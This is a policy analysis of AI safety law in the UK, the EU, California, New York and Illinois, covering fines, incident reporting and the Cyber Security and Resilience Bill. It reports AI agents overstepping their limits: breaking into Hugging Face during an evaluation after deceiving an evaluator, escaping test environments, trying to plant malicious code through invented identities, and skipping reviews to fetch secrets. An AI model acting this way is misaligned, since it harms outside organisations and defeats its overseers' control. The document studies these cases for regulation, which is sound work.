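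That promise brought in more money, but companies that gave generously were still competing with others that gave almost nothing, and researchers and treatment services still depended on donations from the industry whose harms they dealt with. Ministers finally used the power in April 2025. Companies now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their takings after paying out winnings, depending on the type of gambling, and can lose their licences if they don't pay. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, and public bodies now decide how to spend it.

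The levy was much easier to define than a standard for smart devices, because compliance simply meant paying 1.1%. Ministers also needed no new Act to impose it, which makes the delay more striking. The power to regulate chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 could likewise go unused for years if ministers prefer to negotiate with the companies.

### The largest possible fines

Neither the device law nor the Online Safety Act applies to a company merely for training a model. An AI developer with worldwide revenue of £10 billion would be subject to both if it also sold a smart speaker and ran a social network.

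The maximum fine under the device law is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a developer with worldwide revenue of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million for a single breach. Under the Online Safety Act, the limit is £18 million or 10%, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, so the same developer could be fined up to £1 billion.

Both calculations assume that all of the revenue counts. The Acts refer to "qualifying worldwide revenue", which ministers can define by regulation for the device law and Ofcom can define for the Online Safety Act. A fine under the device law must also be proportionate to the breach and take account of anything the company has done to put it right.

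The device law allows an additional penalty of up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues after the deadline for paying the main fine. The imagined developer takes in about that much every minute. Such a penalty might worry a small importer but would hardly influence a large AI company.

Another weakness of basing maximum fines on a percentage of revenue is that a new laboratory might have billions of pounds from investors and a dangerous model but no customers. Under the device formula, it could be fined at most £10 million.

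### Which route suits AI?

| Route | How fast can it change? | How certain is it for companies? | What does Parliament control? | Does it work without a settled test of safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty with approved codes | Quickly; the regulator revises a code with a minister's consent | Moderate | The duty, but not the codes | Yes; the duty covers dangers missing from the codes |
| Duty with a safe harbour | More slowly, if Parliament reviews each code | High for those who follow the code | The duty, and a veto over Ofcom's codes | Poorly; it can protect a company that follows an outdated code |
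| Detailed regulations | In months or years | High | A vote or a veto, usually without amendments | Only for simple conduct, such as reporting |
| Designated standards | Slowly, because experts have to agree | High | The broad requirement, but not the standard | Poorly |
| Licensing | Quickly for conditions; slowly for new licences | Low before approval, high afterwards | The scheme, but not individual licences | Partly; the company has to persuade the regulator |
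| Government contracts | With the next contract | High, once signed | Very little | Partly; the buyer can ask for access and evidence |
| Negligence claims | Over years, after harm | Low | Nothing, unless it changes the law | Partly; a judge decides afterwards |

A general duty is the best way to handle the uncertainty about AI, because it requires a company to deal with a danger even if no rule covers it. Companies could reasonably object that they would not know in advance what the duty required, and that punishing them for guessing wrongly is unfair. But British employers have been under such a duty for 50 years, and approved codes have made it more predictable.

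A court would find the duty harder to apply to AI than to a cooling tower, because it needs a rough idea of the risk to decide whether a precaution was grossly disproportionate. Expert witnesses might disagree about whether a model had a one in ten or a one in a million chance of helping someone carry out a serious attack. The 1974 Act makes the employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Placing the same burden of proof on AI developers would help, because they know most about their own models.

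Licensing is the strongest way to prevent irreversible harm. An open-weight model cannot be recalled like a smart doorbell, because anyone can download its trained parameters and keep them. A regulator with the power to license releases could block a dangerous model before it is released. But without an agreed safety test, the regulator might approve dangerous models or block harmless ones, and developers would have little idea what evidence would satisfy it.

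Detailed regulations are better suited to requirements that anyone can check, such as whether a developer gave the institute access, kept records of its tests or reported an escape. Ministers could introduce these first, as they did with the simplest parts of the device code, and use a broader duty for the rest. Parliament can combine the two in one Act, as it did in 1974. MPs would then vote once on developers' duty to take "reasonably practicable" precautions to protect the public, but might never vote on the codes that specify those precautions.

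## What happened where AI safety commitments became law?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned some of AI companies' safety promises into legal duties. Their laws make it easier to tell whether a company has published what it should. But the American laws largely let each company decide how safe its models have to be. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under any of these laws.

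The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI, and one part applies to developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies only to frontier models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy much of SB 53's wording.

### Who has to do what

| Law | Who has the fullest duties | What they must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
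| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models against theft, report serious incidents | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025; enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
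| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, and file a statement on who owns and runs the company | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, and pay for a yearly independent audit | The auditor and the state's emergency agency; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties: 1 January 2028 |

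The thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. Only a handful of models had passed the American threshold when Illinois acted, but analysts expect about 30 to have passed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

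The EU also places lighter duties on developers of less powerful general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these developers must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The American laws have a gap for well-funded companies with low revenue. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million still has to report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to "large" developers, those above that threshold. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could therefore hide an incident without risking one of these fines.

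### Following your own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. But an analysis for the California Legislature notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

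SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their safety promises, but also a reason to make weaker ones. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that can break into a company's network unaided, while another promises only to "consider additional safeguards" for such a model. If both release one, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law did not forbid the change. The rule would be more useful against the unexplained changes that Zhu found in other companies' frameworks, because a company can now be fined for making a material change without explaining it.

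SB 53 also removes much of the doubt about when a company must publish its safety results. The Seoul commitments had no deadline, so Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to dispute. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. "Deploy" means making the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company probably could not delay the report by calling a public release a "preview".

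### Setting the level of safety

A law can instead set a level of safety that applies regardless of what a company has promised. For example, Britain sets a numerical limit on asbestos fibres in workplaces. A law could also forbid companies from releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and leave the courts to decide what is unreasonable.

The California and New York legislatures both passed bans on releasing AI models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's ban was in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. New York's legislature passed its ban in 2025, but the final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits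 it.

The EU's rules come closer to setting a required level of safety. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not they have promised to. If the AI Office thinks a company's measures are inadequate, it can demand better ones. In extreme cases, it can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

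A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify these and must not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. As with the approved codes in British health and safety law, a company need not follow the code but must still meet the underlying duty. Like the American laws, the code sets no numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be.

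Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest. Both companies still had to obey the Act. The Commission said that companies outside the code would have to show how they complied and might receive more requests for information. Signing was voluntary, and neither company appears to have been penalised for not signing the full code.

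### What counts as an incident

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Like the White House commitments of 2023, it sets no deadline in days, but the code does. The three American laws define an incident almost identically but set different deadlines.

| Regime | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents in which its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
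| California | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours after establishing that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Illinois | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also make it harder to gain time by investigating slowly, because the deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

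A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, comes about and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

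The last category can cover an incident that harms no one, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The other three require harm. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists this harm requirement among the changes that narrowed SB 53 before it passed. As a result, if someone stole a model's weights, the developer might not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

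In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but no deaths or injuries were reported, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California therefore depends mainly on the last category. The agents had deceived an evaluator earlier in the year, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack rather than trying to make them deceive it. But lawyers could dispute whether this showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

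If the attack did qualify, California's deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. The code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July, and a 72-hour deadline on 23 July. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). None of these rules would therefore have produced an earlier public warning, although they might have made a difference with a company that wanted to keep quiet.

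The public may never see the reports the law requires, because all three states exempt them from freedom of information requests. But California will publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

### The EU's first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent developers requests about the security of their models, outside evaluation and how they monitor use after release. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries or taken part in informal talks.

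Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". His firm represents model developers in the EU and had direct experience of the AI Office's supervision, so his date is probably more accurate for at least some of the requests.

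The requests were probably binding despite their optional-sounding title, because Article 91 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to supply the information and Article 101 allows fines if they do not. Under the rules for certain AI systems, by contrast, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their agents broke into outside organisations, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Britain's AI Security Institute could have asked the companies for more, but could not have required them to answer.

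Euronews reported that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules would not cover some of the dangers that arise before release. The Commission could still ask how a company protects the models it already sells in Europe.

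The AI Office also wants to test models itself. The Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has received is not enough. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

### California takes OpenAI to court

SB 53, California's AI safety law, has already given outsiders a specific standard to check companies against. In September, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its latest releases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and that the Midas Project said OpenAI had not done so. The accusation does not prove a violation, but before 2026 such a failure would have broken only a voluntary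 commitment.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He calls this a public nuisance and an unfair or fraudulent business practice, and says the company's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and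 new safeguards it had produced since July.

The Associated Press account of the complaint does not mention SB 53, so it is unclear whether Bonta also relies on it. He had good reason to use older laws, because SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty and he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Under the older laws, he also doesn't have to show that the attack fits SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. But those laws were not written for AI, and the court has yet to decide whether they apply to a company's internal tests.

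### Who checks the paperwork

Bonta's case began with an incident that was already widely known. The advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so California would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who report dangers. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

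New York's new office can write more rules on reporting and publication. Illinois went further by requiring audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor a fee that cannot depend on the result, and must publish the report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

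The auditor has to check whether the company followed its framework and the other requirements, but not whether the framework was good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The auditor could still catch a company that never ran a test it had promised, which an outsider would struggle to discover.

### Pressure from Washington

The federal government could also override these state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon after the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order threatened states with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts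 to stop states from regulating AI.

New York weakened its RAISE Act before it took effect. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final version cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The legislature had passed the original bill, so it was willing to go further than the governor eventually did.

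### What the fines would mean for a large developer

Take a developer with worldwide revenue of £10 billion, and assume an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Law | Maximum fine | How long the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | £300 million | 11 days |
| California, each violation | About £770,000 | 40 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, first violation | About £770,000 | 40 minutes |
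| New York or Illinois, each later violation | About £2.3 million | 2 hours |

California would have to prove about 390 separate violations, and get the maximum for each, to match one maximum EU fine.

Paying the smaller fines could cost less than obeying the law. Suppose the developer's new model would raise its revenue by 1%, but its safety report needs another three weeks. Waiting would cost about £5.8 million in lost sales, while releasing the model without the report would risk a fine of £770,000 in California, if the state treated it as a single violation. The company might still wait to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit like Bonta's.

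### Disclosure is easier to measure than safety

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four. Anyone can already count how many companies have published a framework, or check whether a safety report came out on time. But counting frameworks could overstate the law's effect, because most leading developers had published theirs before the law required them to.

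It is much harder to tell whether the laws have made AI safer. They did not prevent OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from breaking into other organisations in 2026, when both companies already had duties under SB 53 and the AI Act. But nobody knows how many such incidents there would have been without the laws. The same companies sell the same models almost everywhere, so there is no obvious group of unregulated developers to compare them with.

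Serious incidents are also too rare for one year's total to prove much. If developers had an average of two a year and the law changed nothing, they would still have one or none in about two years out of five by chance. A reporting duty also complicates the comparison, since known incidents may rise because companies have stopped hiding them.

Researchers could learn more by comparing a company's claims with what someone else finds. The AI Office could test whether a model's safeguards work as well as its developer reported, and repeat the test on the next model. Illinois' auditors, whose duties begin in 2028, will be able to compare a company's internal records with its framework.

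## What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill do about AI?

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which was still before Parliament in early December 2026, mainly aims to keep services such as hospitals and water supplies running. In October the government added a clause on AI agents that would let ministers gather information after some incidents, but the Bill would create no general safety duty for companies that build AI models. It is the UK's nearest equivalent to the rules in California and the EU that already require AI developers to report certain serious incidents.

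### Who would have to report

The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security and reporting duties for organisations that provide essential services, including energy, transport, water and health. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* lists the groups it would add:

- data centres
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems for them
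- large load controllers, which can remotely raise or lower large amounts of electricity use, for example by managing networks of car chargers
- critical suppliers, which a regulator designates because an essential service depends on them

A cyber attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for the NHS, shows why suppliers matter. The NHS cancelled about 11,000 appointments, and the government put the cost to taxpayers at £32.7 million. The duties on managed service providers would fall mainly on large and medium-sized companies, but Felix's *Building a resilient nation* points out that regulators could designate a small company as a critical supplier.

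Under the Bill, an organisation would have to send its regulator a short notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, and a full report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, would also receive both. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that data centres and IT providers would then have to tell the customers they had probably harmed.

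The reporting duty would also cover significant incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. If engineers at a water company shut a hacker out of its control system before the hacker changed anything, the company might still have to report the intrusion. The Bill would therefore require reports of some near misses, but only from organisations it regulates.

The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An IT supplier with an annual turnover of £50 million could therefore be fined about a third of that turnover. The law on smart devices has the same 4% limit. AI developers would face these fines only if the Bill applied to them.

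### How AI got into the Bill

Ministers introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Bill had no clause on AI. In February 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed that incident reports should state whether an AI system had failed in a way not seen before in that sector, even if someone had prevented the damage. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that the minister defended the Bill as "technology-agnostic" and that Spencer withdrew his amendment.

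The minister had a point, because losing an appointment harms a patient just as much whether AI or ordinary software caused it. But if the same AI agent failed in the same way at five hospitals, a regulator that never asked about AI might not notice the connection.

On 14 July a minister told the Lords that "we regulate only where we must" and called the scope of the existing regulations "precise", according to Westminster Brief. OpenAI's agents had finished attacking Hugging Face the day before, and the public heard about the attack on 16 July.

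Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, that the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with AI cyber risks and loss of control. He mentioned finding and reporting near misses, reducing risks that AI spreads across several organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them.

He also announced that officials were planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are helping. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Such a plan would help officials contain an incident but would not require companies to report one.

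In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Frontier AI has the opposite problem, because the institute has more than 100 technical specialists but no law for them to help enforce.

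### What the AI clause would allow

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government said the aim was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and that industry consultation and secondary legislation would follow.

Two commentators have described the clause very differently. In an UnHerd article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that ministers would have "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could also make developers carry out tests, she wrote, and impose sanctions on those that refused. In *Cyber security*, an LBC opinion piece written after MPs had debated the clause, Miller described a power to gather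 information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

Miller's account probably describes better what the clause would do at first. The words he quotes refer to an incident that has already happened, and the government also says it aims to learn from incidents, so a minister who was only worried about a new model would have no incident to ask about.

Smith's account is more useful as a warning about how the power might be used later. Ministers have not yet written the regulations, and Parliament will probably be unable to amend them. If the power is as wide as she believes, a future minister could use it to require tests, and the clause might then do much more than those who voted for it expected.

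Her claim about foreign companies depends on the rules for critical suppliers. She argues that if an energy company used an AI model, a regulator could designate the model's developer. That is possible, but the power to do so has been in the Bill since 2025 and does not depend on the new clause. As introduced, the Bill allowed designation only if a company supplied a regulated organisation directly and a failure could cause serious disruption. A developer might qualify if its agent helps to balance the electricity grid, but would be very unlikely to qualify if its chatbot drafts letters for the energy company.

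Smith says a developer of an open-weight model could qualify too. It is less clear how, because an energy company can download such a model from a public website without dealing with the developer.

Designation would also do little by itself, since the Bill leaves most of a critical supplier's duties to later regulations. Once those regulations were in place, a designated developer could face inspections and fines much like those that already apply to water companies, though a foreign developer might still refuse to pay.

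### An agent that stops a hospital's bookings

Suppose a company with 300 staff runs the booking system for an NHS hospital and uses an AI agent to delete old records. At 9am on Monday the agent starts deleting live appointments. Nobody notices until noon, and by then the hospital can't make new ones.

The company is a managed service provider, so it would have to notify the Information Commissioner by noon on Tuesday and send a full report by noon on Thursday. It would also have to tell the hospital and any other customers it had probably harmed. The hospital would have to report separately if the disruption to patients was serious enough. These duties don't depend on the AI clause, because the reporting rules cover accidents and attacks involving any technology.

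The clause would matter when officials tried to find out why it happened. Because the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the government could probably require the company to explain what those instructions were and how staff had supervised the agent. But if the company had kept no record of the agent's actions, it might have little to hand over.

The developer that sold the agent to the company would have no duty to report unless a regulator had designated it as a critical supplier and regulations required it to. But it may be the only company that knows whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere. Officials could ask it, but their power to compel an answer would depend on the regulations.

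If the IT company had five staff instead of 300, it would probably be too small to count as a regulated managed service provider. Only the hospital would then have to report, unless a regulator had designated the IT company.

### An agent that leaves a developer's laboratory

Suppose a developer in London is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. On Friday night the agent gets out of its test environment and into the servers of a small video game company. The developer shuts it down on Sunday, and no essential service is affected.

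Neither company would have to report the incident under the Bill, because neither making video games nor training an AI model is an essential service. If the agent had copied players' personal details, the games company might have to tell the Information Commissioner under data protection law, but that report would be about the data and might not explain how the agent had escaped.

The AI clause probably wouldn't help either. The developer had plainly lost control of an agent, but ministers have presented the clause as a way to protect essential services, and the incident didn't involve any. The government could ask the developer what had happened, as it can today, but the developer could decline to answer.

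If a regulator had already designated the developer as a critical supplier, perhaps because a hospital relied on its models, regulations might require a report. But the designation applies to the service the developer supplies to the hospital, so an escape from a separate research laboratory might still not be covered.

If the agent had entered a water company's systems instead, the water company would have had 24 hours to report it, but the developer would still have had no duty. The Bill's requirements depend on where an escaped agent ends up, even though the escape may be equally worrying in both cases and the developer is best placed to prevent the next one.

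### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, said some of its online services were disrupted. It later confirmed a cyber attack. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Andy Burnham told MPs three days later that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", judging by the speed and nature of the activity. Payments continued, and he said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

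IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautioned that his early assessment was not a finished forensic finding, and the government had not identified the attackers or their tools. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of cyber defences across government.

The attack made the Bill look more urgent, and Burnham has promised to pass it. But its main duties do not apply to government departments, although they could apply to a company that runs a department's IT. The AI clause would probably not have applied either, because if criminals told an agent to break into the department and it did so, nobody had lost control of it.

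The Bill's ordinary security duties would be more useful against attacks like this. Burnham said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK, the agency found that the attackers were using known weaknesses and that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Organisations can fix known weaknesses, and a regulator can fine those that don't without having to decide whether an attacker used AI.

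### Too much power for ministers, or too little?

Smith mainly objects that ministers introduced an important power late and with little scrutiny. She expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause. MPs did debate it on 24 November, but they made little progress. Miller reports that Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her. Companies could fairly ask how to prepare for a power if the minister responsible can't say when he would use it.

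Lord Holmes, who had earlier proposed a separate AI regulator, objected to other late additions. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government proposed 64 amendments. Holmes said they would let ministers set up a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. He proposed 48 amendments of his own.

Smith also fears that regulation will delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research by GovAI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK has no AI law, so its figure must have other causes. It may reflect data protection or online safety rules, or a company's decision to launch at home first. A duty to answer questions after an incident would give a developer less reason to delay a launch than a duty to get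 approval first.

Ministers have answered these worries mainly by promising consultation. Narayan said the government would work through its proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out. Consultation should improve the regulations, but it will not limit the power, and a later government could consult and then go further.

Other critics want more. Miller, chief technology officer of the security company HelmGuard, argues that "you can't lose oversight you never had" and that businesses should have to know what their agents do. HelmGuard found its own agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so it caused no incident, and under the Bill any report would be voluntary. HelmGuard would benefit if more businesses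 monitored their agents, but Miller's example still shows a gap between the clause and Narayan's statement. Narayan said near misses were among the first things the government would look at, but the clause ministers proposed a week later does not require anyone to report one.

Lord Birt thinks the Bill is too narrow because it covers only 12 sectors. Miller recalls that one cyber attack stopped Marks & Spencer from selling online for weeks and another closed Jaguar Land Rover's plants for over a month. The Bill does not count clothes shops or car factories as essential services. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding sectors as threats change, but ministers rejected the idea. Lord Tarassenko proposed separate amendments on the AI Security Institute's legal powers.

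The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the most far-reaching amendment. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Control AI backed the plan, but the government did not endorse it. Unlike a power to gather information, a shutdown power would let ministers stop a dangerous system. But it would work only on computers within the UK's reach, and much of the computing behind the models that British people use is abroad.

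### What has to happen before the clause takes effect

The Bill has taken more than a year. The Commons carried it over from one session to the next, and it reached the Lords in June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords amended it, and on 24 November the Commons considered their changes and sent back some of its own. The Lords were due to consider these on 7 December. At this stage the two Houses can debate only the parts on which they still disagree.

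Once both Houses agree on the Bill, it can receive royal assent and become an Act. Ministers must then bring its provisions into force and consult on the AI regulations before making them. They have not said when those regulations will be ready. Until then, a company that loses control of an AI agent will not have to tell the government any more about it than it does now.

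## What would a UK law on frontier AI contain?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers ask questions after some accidents with AI agents. Four other proposals from Parliament would put duties on companies before anything went wrong. The most comprehensive on frontier AI is *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

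The House of Commons business committee began its hearings on AI safety on 13 October. According to its press release, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The Society for Computers and Law reports that the developers said they would not release unsafe models, but each company uses its own definition of "unsafe" and judges its own models against it.

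### The ten gaps

The committee found ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, which fall into six groups:

- Limits: nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
- Access and verification: no law gives testers access to models, and nobody independent has to check developers' safety claims.
- Controls before release: the law does too little about training, containment and companies' internal use of their models. It doesn't require evidence of safety before release, and has too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
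- Incidents: developers have no general duty to report incidents or near misses.
- Powers to stop: no authority can halt unsafe development or deployment.
- Liability and whistleblowing: victims lack good routes to compensation, and staff who raise concerns lack protection.

The committee wants ministers to set the limits, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. If Parliament instead let each developer choose its own limits, the UK would repeat a weakness of California's law, under which a company with a vague safety framework has few specific commitments it could violate.

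Limits would be much easier to enforce if they named specific capabilities that testers could check. For example, ministers could forbid the release of any model that can take over a hospital's network without human help, and testers could check for this by running the model on a copy of such a network. A ban on models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public" would be harder to enforce because the regulator and the developer would argue about what the phrase meant.

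### What would a compulsory test cover?

Parliament could easily require developers to give testers access before release. Specifying what testers should have access to would be harder, as the institute's own tests in July showed. The institute ran AI agents 122 times over four days and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code.

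The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Customers don't normally get a model set up this way, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. But testers would probably have missed this behaviour if they had only had the model with its filters on and no internet access. If an Act entitled testers only to "the model", a developer could comply by handing over the version in which such problems are hardest to find.

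A well-drafted access duty would otherwise largely meet the four conditions for an enforceable rule. The developer would owe the duty. Regulations could state how many weeks before release the developer must give testers the model, and with which tools. The regulator would notice many breaches without an inspection, because the developer would be selling a model that no tester had seen. The regulator could then suspend the service or fine the developer. Breaches would be harder to notice when a developer uses a model only internally, because there is no launch.

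The committee also wants developers of high-risk systems to back up their safety claims with evidence. That would help with the lack of an agreed pass mark, because testers could judge a system against its developer's own claims. If a company claims that its filters stop people from using a model for hacking, and testers quickly get round them, they have shown that the claim is wrong. But companies could respond by making weaker claims, so the duty would work properly only if ministers had also set limits.

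### Stopping training and stopping a release

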